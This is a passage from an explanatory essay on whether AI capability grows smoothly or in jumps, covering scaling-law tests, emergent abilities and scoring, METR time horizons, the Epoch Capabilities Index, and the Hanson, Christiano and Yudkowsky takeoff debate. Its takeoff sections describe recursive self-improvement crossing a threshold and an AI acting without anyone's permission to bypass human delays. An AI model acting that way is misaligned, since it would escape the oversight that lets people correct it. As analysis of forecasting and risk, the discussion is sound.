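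A formula based on the quantization model has also worked well in a practical test. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million tokens. Because the text was limited, they trained each model on the same text repeatedly. The standard Chinchilla formula adds separate terms for model size and data, so extra data should help small and large models equally, but in these experiments it helped large models more.

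The quantization formula predicts this, because a network can use additional text only if it has room for more skills. The formula's typical error was 0.013, compared with 0.027 for the Chinchilla formula, which has one more adjustable parameter. A modified version with an adjustable transition between the two limits reduced the error to 0.008. Both versions of the quantization formula use only the total number of skills, which they treat as a continuous quantity. Their accuracy supports the idea that size and data limit the same thing, but they would fit just as well if every skill grew gradually.

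A better test would make rare skills even rarer without changing the network or anything else about the problem. The quantization model predicts that this would raise the scaling exponent, while the geometric theory predicts no change unless the number of dimensions also changes. Minniti and colleagues found that the exponents did follow the skill frequencies, but their data was made of separate skills. For ordinary text, researchers would also need to choose skills in advance and test them at closely spaced points in several training runs. If learning is discrete, the loss on different skills should drop sharply at different times. The geometric theory predicts gradual improvement in each skill, however finely the researchers divide the text.

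### When scoring creates the jump

Sometimes a jump comes from how performance is measured instead of from the model. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to "emergent abilities", where small language models scored close to chance on a task and larger ones suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from scores that give no credit for a partly correct answer.

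If a model gets each token right with probability q, and its errors are independent, it gets all m tokens of an answer right with probability q^m. Raising q from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the chance of getting 20 tokens right from 12% to 82%. In the next table, the error rate halves at each step, so progress on individual tokens is steady on a logarithmic scale.

| Errors per token | All 20 tokens correct | All 100 tokens correct |
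|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | under 0.001% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 1.25% | 78% | 28% |
| 0.625% | 88% | 53% |

On a test with 1,000 questions, a model that makes errors on 10% of tokens would almost certainly get none of the longer answers right. After its error rate halved three times, to 1.25%, it would get more than a quarter of them right. When Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers to give partial credit, the improvement became much smoother. They also found that most of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under scoring methods that were all-or-nothing or otherwise changed abruptly.

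The argument depends on errors being independent. Suppose each answer consists of 20 tokens, each a 0 or a 1. A model that gets 90% of tokens right, with independent errors, gets about 12% of answers completely right. A model that knows the right method for 80% of problems and guesses on the others also gets 90% of tokens right, but it gets about 80% of answers completely right. Both models have the same average accuracy per token, so researchers have to look at how errors cluster within answers to distinguish them.

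Gradual improvement in per-token accuracy can also have abrupt practical consequences. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit may go to the wrong account. For someone who needs the whole answer to be correct, an all-or-nothing score is the right measure, although partial credit gives earlier warning of improvement.

Some jumps remain even when the score gives partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain them. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers on ten problems, including binary addition and finding the shortest path through a network. They measured the loss, which improves whenever the model gives a higher probability to the right token. On six of the ten problems, the loss changed slowly over a wide range of computing power and then fell rapidly. For addition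 and three others, it stayed nearly constant before dropping almost to zero.

But the models had been making progress before the loss fell. The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that detect particular information in a network's internal activity. While the models were still adding badly, the probes became better at detecting the carries, the digits that pass from one column of a sum to the next. When the researchers erased the carry information from a model that could add 16-bit numbers, its loss rose from less than a billionth to 0.03. Erasing random information made almost no difference. Erasing information about a bit of the first number had no effect for 16-bit sums but a large effect for 32-bit ones.

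Abrupt learning in the output can therefore follow gradual learning inside the network, just as mice learned to tell tones apart before they reliably acted on the difference. Someone watching the carries would have seen that a model was about to learn addition, even though the loss gave little warning. Naidu and colleagues knew to look for carries because they knew how addition works. For skills such as writing a persuasive essay or debugging a large program, no one has a comparable list of intermediate steps to watch.

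## What AI capability trends are made of

Nobody has a complete list of the skills a commercial AI model has, so the best-known trends in AI capability are built from test scores. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) both fit logistic curves to these scores to produce one number per model. These curves show how a model's success depends on the difficulty of the test, not how a technology develops over time.

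### How the two measures work

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon as a way to express AI ability in human terms. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each AI model on the task six times and fits this curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

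Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The curve is smooth partly because it averages over tasks on which the model either nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took humans between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

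The ECI has no human times to refer to. It estimates an ability C for every model, along with a difficulty D and a steepness a for every benchmark, so that the following formula matches the known scores as closely as possible:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Dividing the expected score by the expected failure rate gives odds of exp(a(C − D)), so each extra ECI point multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor. In METR's formula the odds are (h/t)^β, so each doubling of the horizon also multiplies the odds by a constant. Linear growth in the ECI and exponential growth in time horizons can therefore describe the same progress.

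Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. At 14 ECI points a year, the time horizon would double about every 130 days, which is close to METR's own figure for models released since 2023.

### Saturation without a breakthrough

A steady rise in the ECI produces an S-curve on each benchmark because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks with steep curves saturate quickly.

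FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, saturated within 14 months. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. Steady growth in ability could produce this rise if the odds of solving a problem grew by about 61% a month. The scores at two-month intervals would then be: 5%, 12%, 26%, 48%, 70%, 86%, 94% and 98%. The score would gain 22 points between months 6 and 8 but only 4 in the last two months, although ability would grow by the same amount in both periods.

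The real path was probably less even. Tech Jack Solutions reports that GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026, set a record of 40% on Tier 4, when steady growth would have given about 83%. But Epoch AI corrected the problems in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of problems across all FrontierMath tiers, and the 97.6% comes from the corrected set. If Tier 4 had the same share of errors, and every error made a right answer count as wrong, a perfect model could have scored only 58% before the correction. GPT-5.5 Pro's 40% would then have been 69% of the possible maximum. The correction could therefore explain much of the apparent surge, though some errors may not have had this effect.

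The final score is also a poor guide to ability. The corrected set has 43 problems, so 97.6% means 42 right answers, and one fewer would have roughly halved the estimated odds of answering correctly. Above a certain level, the benchmark can't distinguish between models.

A real leap in ability would look different from steady progress across several benchmarks. Steady progress saturates easy benchmarks before hard ones, while a leap should raise scores on benchmarks of many difficulties at the same time.

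### METR's series

METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026 and tested 14 models on the new version. The next table shows results for six of them, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Released | Horizon on the old tasks (minutes) | Horizon on the new tasks (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
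| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The growth rate depends heavily on where the line starts, as the doubling times show.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
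|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 2019 figure for the new tasks uses old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. Changing the tasks made growth since 2023 look faster because the estimates for early models fell and those for recent ones rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

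Part of the speed-up since 2024 could come from the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. GPT-4 was near the bottom of that range, so a modest improvement would have been enough to lift the horizon past 30 minutes. But this flat region can't explain the fast growth that followed. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320 in nine months, doubling every 113 days.

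The shortage of long tasks is the main limit on the series. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take humans eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on just five of those and used estimates for the rest. If all 31 took exactly eight hours and β were 1, a model would have a horizon of 75 hours if it solved 28 of them, 116 hours if it solved 29, and 240 hours if it solved 30. A single lucky success could therefore add months of apparent progress.

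METR (2026) called the enlarged set "nearly saturated" in a February progress report. It first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to 12 after correcting a statistical mistake in March. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its measurements above that level were unreliable.

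METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse when the work required judgement. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, and they were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

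Results from real work are lower still. Naam compared the horizons that ECI scores imply with data from inside AI companies. He found that models completed 80% of real research tasks only if the tasks took people about nine minutes at Google, or 16 minutes at OpenAI after he adjusted for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks. The benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Specialists who know a project may work up to ten times faster than the programmers METR timed, but that would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. So the smooth exponential describes well-specified tasks that a computer can score, and progress on messier work may follow a different trend.

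### The jumps behind the ECI

The record score on the ECI rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. That gain of 35.5 points came in 22 jumps of very different sizes. By the formula for the effective number of jumps, they were equivalent to about 11 jumps of equal size.

OpenAI's o1-preview and o1, the first two reasoning models, together added about 12 points, roughly a third of the total. OpenAI released both between September and December 2024. At the earlier pace of about 8 points a year, that gain would have taken a year and a half. So by AI Impacts' method, the two models count as a discontinuity of a little over a year, far below the ten-year threshold.

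With an effective number of 11, progress over a period this long would typically vary by 30% if jumps of these sizes arrived at random. That is about 10 points, or about nine months of progress at the recent rate.

The later records were more even. The next table uses Epoch AI's scores and combines models released on the same day.

| New record | Released | ECI | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
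| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.5 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.4 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 155.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | 3.4 |

These seven jumps have an effective number of 5.6, meaning they are as concentrated as 5.6 equal jumps, so no single release dominated. The effective number for the whole series is about 11, or about 10 if same-day releases are combined.

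Revisions can change which models count as records. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so new test results can change the scores of much older models. Tech Jack Solutions gives GPT-5.5 Pro's score as 159, and ProPakistani later reported 160, one point behind Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5. In the edition used here, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.3 and Fable 5 has 161.0, so Fable 5 no longer counts as a record. The revisions to GPT-5.5 Pro's score are larger than many of the jumps. The score's confidence interval is also about 12 points wide, although errors that affect all models equally don't change the gaps between them.

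The choice of release date matters even more. Epoch AI dates o3 to both December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and April 2025, when customers could use it. With the earlier date, almost half of the three-year gain would come from o1-preview, o1 and o3 within 14 weeks. But the score is for the April version, and the December version may have been weaker or stronger.

The calculation also counts releases instead of inventions. Companies combine many improvements in each new model, so a six-point jump may consist of dozens of small advances released together. On the other hand, reasoning training contributed to o1 and to most of the later records. If it supplied a large part of those later gains too, far fewer than 11 equal inventions drove the trend.

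### A model with two S-curves

Ge and colleagues tried to separate the contribution of reasoning training from that of the underlying language models. Their paper contains two fits to METR's data, which critics often conflate.

The simpler fit uses a single logistic S-curve for the time horizon itself. Its inflection point, where growth in minutes per month starts to slow, falls on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at that point, and the models METR tested had horizons of about 100 minutes around that date, so the fit implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

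The more elaborate fit combines two S-curves:

horizon = γ1 × b(t) × (1 + γ2 × r(t))

Here b is the ability of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning training. Both rise from 0 to 1, and r counts only for models that use reasoning. The constants γ1 and γ2 scale their contributions. The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The reasoning date is more than six months after the last model in the data, and only about half of the 15 models had any reasoning training, so it depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

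### What the theorem proves

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about the product of k plain S-curves, spaced evenly in time. The main result follows from one property of the logistic function. If σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the slope of its logarithm is 1 − σ(x). Logarithms turn a product into a sum, so the growth rate of the whole product is:

growth rate = (1 − σ1) + (1 − σ2) + … + (1 − σk)

A component that has barely started contributes almost 1 to this sum, and a saturated one contributes almost 0. The growth rate is therefore roughly the number of components that have not saturated. If three components have midpoints at times 4, 8 and 12, the growth rate is about 3 at time 0, 2 at time 6, 1 at time 10 and 0.1 at time 14.

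Every term can only fall, so growth on a logarithmic scale slows throughout. The exponential rate drops each time a component saturates, although the paper describes growth as continuing exponentially until the last inflection point. With many components, the slowdown could be too gradual to notice for a long time.

METR's trend has instead sped up, with the horizon doubling faster since 2024 than over the whole period since 2019. A fixed set of plain S-curves in this form can't reproduce that. Growth can speed up only if a new factor enters that starts at 1, which is how the fitted model treats reasoning. The theorem therefore applies to a simpler model than the one Ge and colleagues fitted.

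### Why the fits looked good

Ge and colleagues compared curves by their mean squared error, which was 27 for the single S-curve, 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 5, 14 and 18 minutes.

On this scale, the fit depends almost entirely on the longest horizons. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds. A curve that put it at 20 seconds would be ten times too high but would add only 0.09 to the sum of squared errors, while a curve that missed a 170-minute horizon by 10% would add 289. METR fitted its exponential to logarithms, where a tenfold error counts the same for any model, so the comparison penalises the exponential for being fitted to a different measure of error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

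Another of their results confirms the problem. They fitted a version of the two-part model with exponentials in place of the S-curves, and its error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's single exponential. Yet the two-part version becomes a single exponential when γ2 is zero, so it could have matched METR's curve almost exactly if they had fitted both for the same purpose. Its poor score is due more to the fitting method than to any weakness of exponential growth.

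All of these errors also come from the same data the researchers used to fit the curves. With six adjustable numbers and 15 models, a close fit is weak evidence that a curve will predict the next model.

### What happened next

The single S-curve failed quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data and had a horizon of 289 minutes on the old tasks, above the implied ceiling of about 200, though its confidence interval included the ceiling. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the date printed on the paper. METR's corrected estimate of its horizon was 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling. The switch to new tasks explains only part of that gap, because the largest increase it caused for any model was 55%, which would raise the ceiling to a little over five hours.

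Astral Codex Ten makes the same point with a chart on which the next model released is far above the predicted curve. The criticism of the single S-curve is fair, but it is less fair to the paper, which does not claim to be a rigorous forecast.

The two-part model is harder to judge. Ge and colleagues say its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. Continuing METR's original seven-month doubling from the last model in the data gives about four and a half hours for April 2026, but Mythos had already reached at least 16 hours. Both projections were too low because they did not account for the faster growth, and neither predicted a plateau by then.

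The two curves diverge after June 2026. In the fitted model, reasoning is then halfway to its ceiling, so it can contribute less than one more doubling of the horizon. In METR's November results, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, which is evidence against a plateau by that date. The results don't include a horizon on the old tasks, which couldn't have measured one that high, so nobody can add a new point to the original chart.

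Ge and colleagues could also reply that another technology has since begun contributing to the trend. Their model predicts a plateau only if breakthroughs stop. To test that version of the model, forecasters would have to name the component technologies in advance and measure them separately. Otherwise, they could explain any continued growth after the fact by adding another S-curve.

### Which advances mattered most

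Kwa and colleagues attribute the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, stronger logical reasoning and better use of tools. Several inventions may have contributed to each of these abilities.

A more direct approach is to remove one invention at a time and measure what is lost. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues did this for methods developed between 2012 and 2023. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms had cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 over that period. But in the team's small-scale experiments, the main innovations together cut it by less than a factor of ten. They estimated from the literature that the innovations they didn't test added less than another factor of ten.

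Most of the missing progress came from inventions that become more valuable as models grow. Suppose that with computing power C, the old method reaches a loss of A × C^(−p) and the new one reaches B × C^(−q), with q larger than p. To match the new method, the old one needs this many times as much computing power:

advantage = (A/B)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

The advantage grows with C. If q is 20% larger than p, each thousandfold increase in computing power multiplies the advantage by about four. Gundlach and colleagues found a difference of this kind between Transformers and LSTMs, the networks researchers had commonly used for language before. By including such effects, they could account for a factor of about 6,900, most of it from the change from LSTMs to Transformers.

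This is another way for a single invention to produce a smooth trend. Researchers adopted the Transformer within a few years, but its advantage kept growing as companies trained larger models. If computing power rises fourfold a year and q is 20% larger than p, the advantage grows by 32% a year without further discoveries. An observer who measured only efficiency at the frontier might attribute that growth to a steady flow of new ideas. If one change supplied more than half of the progress on a logarithmic scale, the effective number of advances was below four.

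Those results end in 2023, before reasoning training became widespread. The evidence since then, from the ECI, is rougher. The 12 points gained with o1-preview and o1 suggest that reasoning training was the largest single advance, but other training improved too. GPT-4.1, a model without built-in reasoning, scored 137.5 in April 2025, about eight points more than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. By the rule of thumb, that is roughly a threefold increase in time horizon. In the two-part model of Ge and colleagues, the base component passed its midpoint in November 2024 and had only one doubling left. However, GPT-4.1 may have benefited indirectly from reasoning, because developers can train ordinary models on text written by reasoning models.

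### Could steady spending explain the trend?

Steady growth in spending could smooth AI progress just as Greenblatt's steadily improving hardware does. If the time horizon rises as a power of compute, and compute grows by a constant percentage each year, the horizon also grows by a constant percentage each year.

But if that explanation is right, spending must grow faster whenever the trend speeds up. The doubling time since 2024 is less than half the doubling time for the whole period since 2019. If computing power had been growing fourfold a year and nothing else had changed, its growth would have had to rise to about 21-fold a year to produce the new pace.

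Comparisons between individual models also show that capability depends on a model's date and training methods as well as its training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used about 3.3 × 10^25 operations to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 141.8 in February 2025. Fourteen months later, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.7 with less than a third as many, though DeepSeek may have learned from the outputs of stronger models. xAI probably used several times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored about three points lower. The compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

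The money did not grow at a steady rate either. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Investors also fund AI companies, so revenue is an imperfect guide to spending. But if capability simply followed revenue, the ECI should have accelerated after 2024, and it instead rose by about the same number of points each year.

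Spending could therefore explain why the trend has few long interruptions, since it pays for larger models and many experiments at once. It doesn't explain the change of pace in 2024 unless reasoning training or other new methods also contributed. The trend over time isn't enough to separate these causes, because spending, data and knowledge have all grown together.

### A recent change of pace

The capabilities of Anthropic's models may have started improving faster again in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that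 faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. METR concluded that hiring, new data and a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

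The acceleration may have other explanations. Naam argues that Anthropic's public models improved quickly partly because the company was catching up with the leaders, and catching up would not speed up the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. That finding and METR's finding about training compute could both be true, because companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments.

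The same acceleration can look like a jump or a change of slope, depending on which models are included. The blogger thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same growth rate before and after. METR also saw scores for three stronger models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026 but not released. With those included, the faster growth continues after Mythos, and a single jump no longer fits.

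## What follows for the future of AI: the main arguments

People argued about whether AI would improve gradually or suddenly long before trends like METR's were available. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson debated the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later became the main defender of the gradual view. The dispute is about "takeoff", the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI that is far more capable. In a slow takeoff, governments and researchers could test weaker systems first and respond to what they found. In a fast one, whoever built the first powerful system might have no chance to correct a mistake.

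### Hanson's many small innovations

Hanson applies the averaging argument to innovation as a whole. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, he describes innovation as many fairly independent lumps, most of them small, so even the rare big ones barely move the overall curve. A team could get far ahead of its rivals only by finding an unusually large lump, which he considers unlikely.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson proposes using citations to test whether machine learning advances in larger leaps than other fields. He says that citations are about equally concentrated in every academic field, and that the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of the total. If machine learning advanced in larger leaps, he argues, a few papers should receive a larger share of its citations than in other fields. He expects not to find this, but says that finding it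 could change his mind.

But citations may not reflect the size of an advance. They roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the natural logarithm of citations has a standard deviation of 1.1. If a paper's value is proportional to its citations, 1,000 papers average out about as well as 300 equally valuable ones. If its value is proportional to the square of its citations, they average out only about as well as eight equally valuable ones. Papers also attract citations partly because they already have many, which could produce the same pattern of citations in every field, however large its discoveries are. Hanson acknowledged that citations might reflect only a paper's rank within its field, but thought this unlikely.

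He also told AI Impacts that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view. The Transformer is a good candidate, since it supplied most of the algorithmic progress that Gundlach and his colleagues could explain. But its advantage grew over several years as models got larger, and Google published the design, so competitors could use it. One innovation can therefore account for most of a field's progress without giving its inventor a decisive lead.

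Hanson makes one large exception to his argument. He thinks the rate of innovation itself has risen abruptly at least four times.

| What began | Doubling time afterwards | Approximate speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | 30 million years (largest brain size) | From zero |
| Human culture | 250,000 years (population) | 120-fold |
| Farming | 1,000 years (population) | 240-fold |
| Industry | 15 years (world economy) | 60-fold |

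Each change in the economy's growth rate took less time than the economy had needed to double at the previous rate. Hanson suspects that better ways to spread innovations caused all four changes. He expects a fifth within about 150 years, after which the economy would double every few weeks or months.

On a logarithmic scale, the last three speed-ups have an effective number of just under three, which is far too few for averaging to make the growth rate change smoothly. Steady growth since the Industrial Revolution is therefore weak evidence that the rate won't jump again. But there are too few cases to date the next jump precisely, and the 120-fold figure compares the growth of brains with the growth of populations. The exception also concerns the whole economy. Even if AI causes rapid change, Hanson expects it to spread across the world rather than stay within one system.

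### Christiano's weaker systems

Christiano made a more specific forecast in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". World output now doubles about every 25 years. He expects it to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

Christiano argues in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as much impact. Someone will therefore probably build the worse version first, and its effects should already be enormous. Christiano thinks this argument has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Large discontinuities are rare in AI Impacts' data, which is consistent with that.

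A slow takeoff in this sense could still be very fast. In the debate transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano describes AI that makes the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then doubles its speed again after perhaps six months, and again after another three. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. Physical limits would prevent that, but the curve would have no jump before it reached them.

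*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares rapid but continuous AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is unbroken but too steep to ski down. It describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

Christiano's forecast about world output could also fail even if AI improved perfectly smoothly. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI can grow steadily for years while it is too small a share of the economy to affect total output much. Suppose AI supplies 1% of world output and its contribution quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3%.

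| Year | AI | Everything else | Total | Growth since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 102 | 106 | 6% |
| 2 | 16 | 105 | 121 | 14% |
| 3 | 64 | 108 | 172 | 42% |
| 4 | 256 | 111 | 367 | 113% |

The first one-year doubling begins shortly before year 3. Over the four years before that, the economy grows by only about two-thirds, so this counts as a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though AI grows at a constant rate throughout.

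In this model, takeoff is fast if AI grows more than about 3.2-fold a year. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 4.7-fold in 2025. But revenue isn't the same as contribution to world output, and growth could slow long before AI makes up half the economy. Christiano himself gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

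### Yudkowsky's thresholds

Yudkowsky agrees that some measures, such as world output, stay on trend even when the advances behind them are abrupt. He expects world output to stay on trend until an AI abruptly ends the world. He argues that regulation and slow adoption keep most inventions from changing the economy quickly. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, for example, would barely affect how soon people could get it, because approval takes so much longer. But an AI powerful enough to act without anyone's permission could bypass those delays, so the steady trend in world output doesn't limit what a single technology can do.

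His example of a threshold is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that physicists built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. An hour before it could sustain a chain reaction, the pile was almost the same but couldn't. The difference depends on the multiplication factor k, the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one. After n generations, one neutron has become an average of k^n:

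- If k is 0.999, one neutron becomes about 0.00005 after 10,000 generations.
- If k is 1.001, it becomes about 22,000.

Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold. Below the threshold, each improvement would lead to a smaller one until progress died out, while above it, improvements would build on each other. Christiano replies that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky doesn't deny this, but says nothing guarantees that the gap will be five years rather than five days.

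The pile also shows how a threshold can give advance warning. While k is below 1, each stray neutron starts a chain that eventually dies out, with an average total of:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

That is 10 neutrons at k = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Although the pile produced no useful power at this stage, the physicists measured this rise as they added layers and used it to predict when the reaction would sustain itself.

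For AI, the equivalent of k would be how much each improvement helps to produce the next. METR took a step towards estimating this when it tried to measure how much Anthropic's own AI speeds up the company's research. METR's finding that AI caused most of the recent acceleration supports Christiano's prediction that AI will speed up AI research gradually at first, but we can't tell from it how long the gradual stage will last.

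Yudkowsky's other main example is human evolution. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' brain technology but far less than 10% of their impact on the world. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change could greatly increase that ability. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such changes early. This is a good reason to expect fewer such leaps in AI, but it applies best to abilities that developers know how to measure, and Yudkowsky is most worried about a general ability that nobody has yet identified.

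### What AlphaGo shows

In 2016, AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky argues that it contained little new technology yet performed far above the previous trend in computer Go. He concludes that a system with 95% of the necessary ideas needn't have 95% of the ability.

Christiano attributes the jump to investment. Individual programmers had set the previous standard before a large laboratory took up the problem. He estimates that the result was only a few years ahead of the trend, and expects that progress would look smooth if plotted against research spending. He admits he doesn't know the history in much detail.

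Even if performance rises smoothly with spending, it will jump when spending jumps. Christiano's case for gradual AI progress therefore depends on heavy investment before AI becomes extremely powerful. He expects leading projects to have found the easy gains by then, so that a newcomer with a small budget can't get far ahead. He also says his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if research spending jumped to $1 trillion in a single year after totaling only $100 billion in all previous years.

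Yudkowsky answers that a large total budget doesn't guarantee that anyone is funding the most important idea. The Wright brothers built the first successful aeroplane with a tiny share of the money spent on transport research. Many companies were investing in better software when AlphaGo appeared, but Yudkowsky says no other medium-sized team with comparable computing power was trying to build a system like it. An AI industry that spends trillions could also overlook an important approach.

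Hanson accepts that AlphaGo was a lump, but considers it in line with the previous 70 years of computing. He compares such events to earthquakes, and argues that one large earthquake shouldn't much change an estimate of how often they happen, though two in quick succession would be stronger evidence. This argument is reasonable if the original estimate allowed for earthquakes that large, but if it implied that they were almost impossible, even one should change it a lot.

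Smooth trends can't settle the argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano, because both would forecast the next few years by extending straight lines. In the comments on the transcript, they did find one forecast they disagreed on, which was whether AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance, and Christiano eventually gave it 8%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025.

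In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold, but not the hardest one. Yudkowsky had given a gold-medal performance at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so a reader who had trusted both equally should then have favoured Yudkowsky by at least two to one. The result shows that progress was faster than either man had thought likely. It is weaker evidence that progress came in a jump, because Google DeepMind had missed gold by only one point the year before.

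### Will the next S-curve arrive on time?

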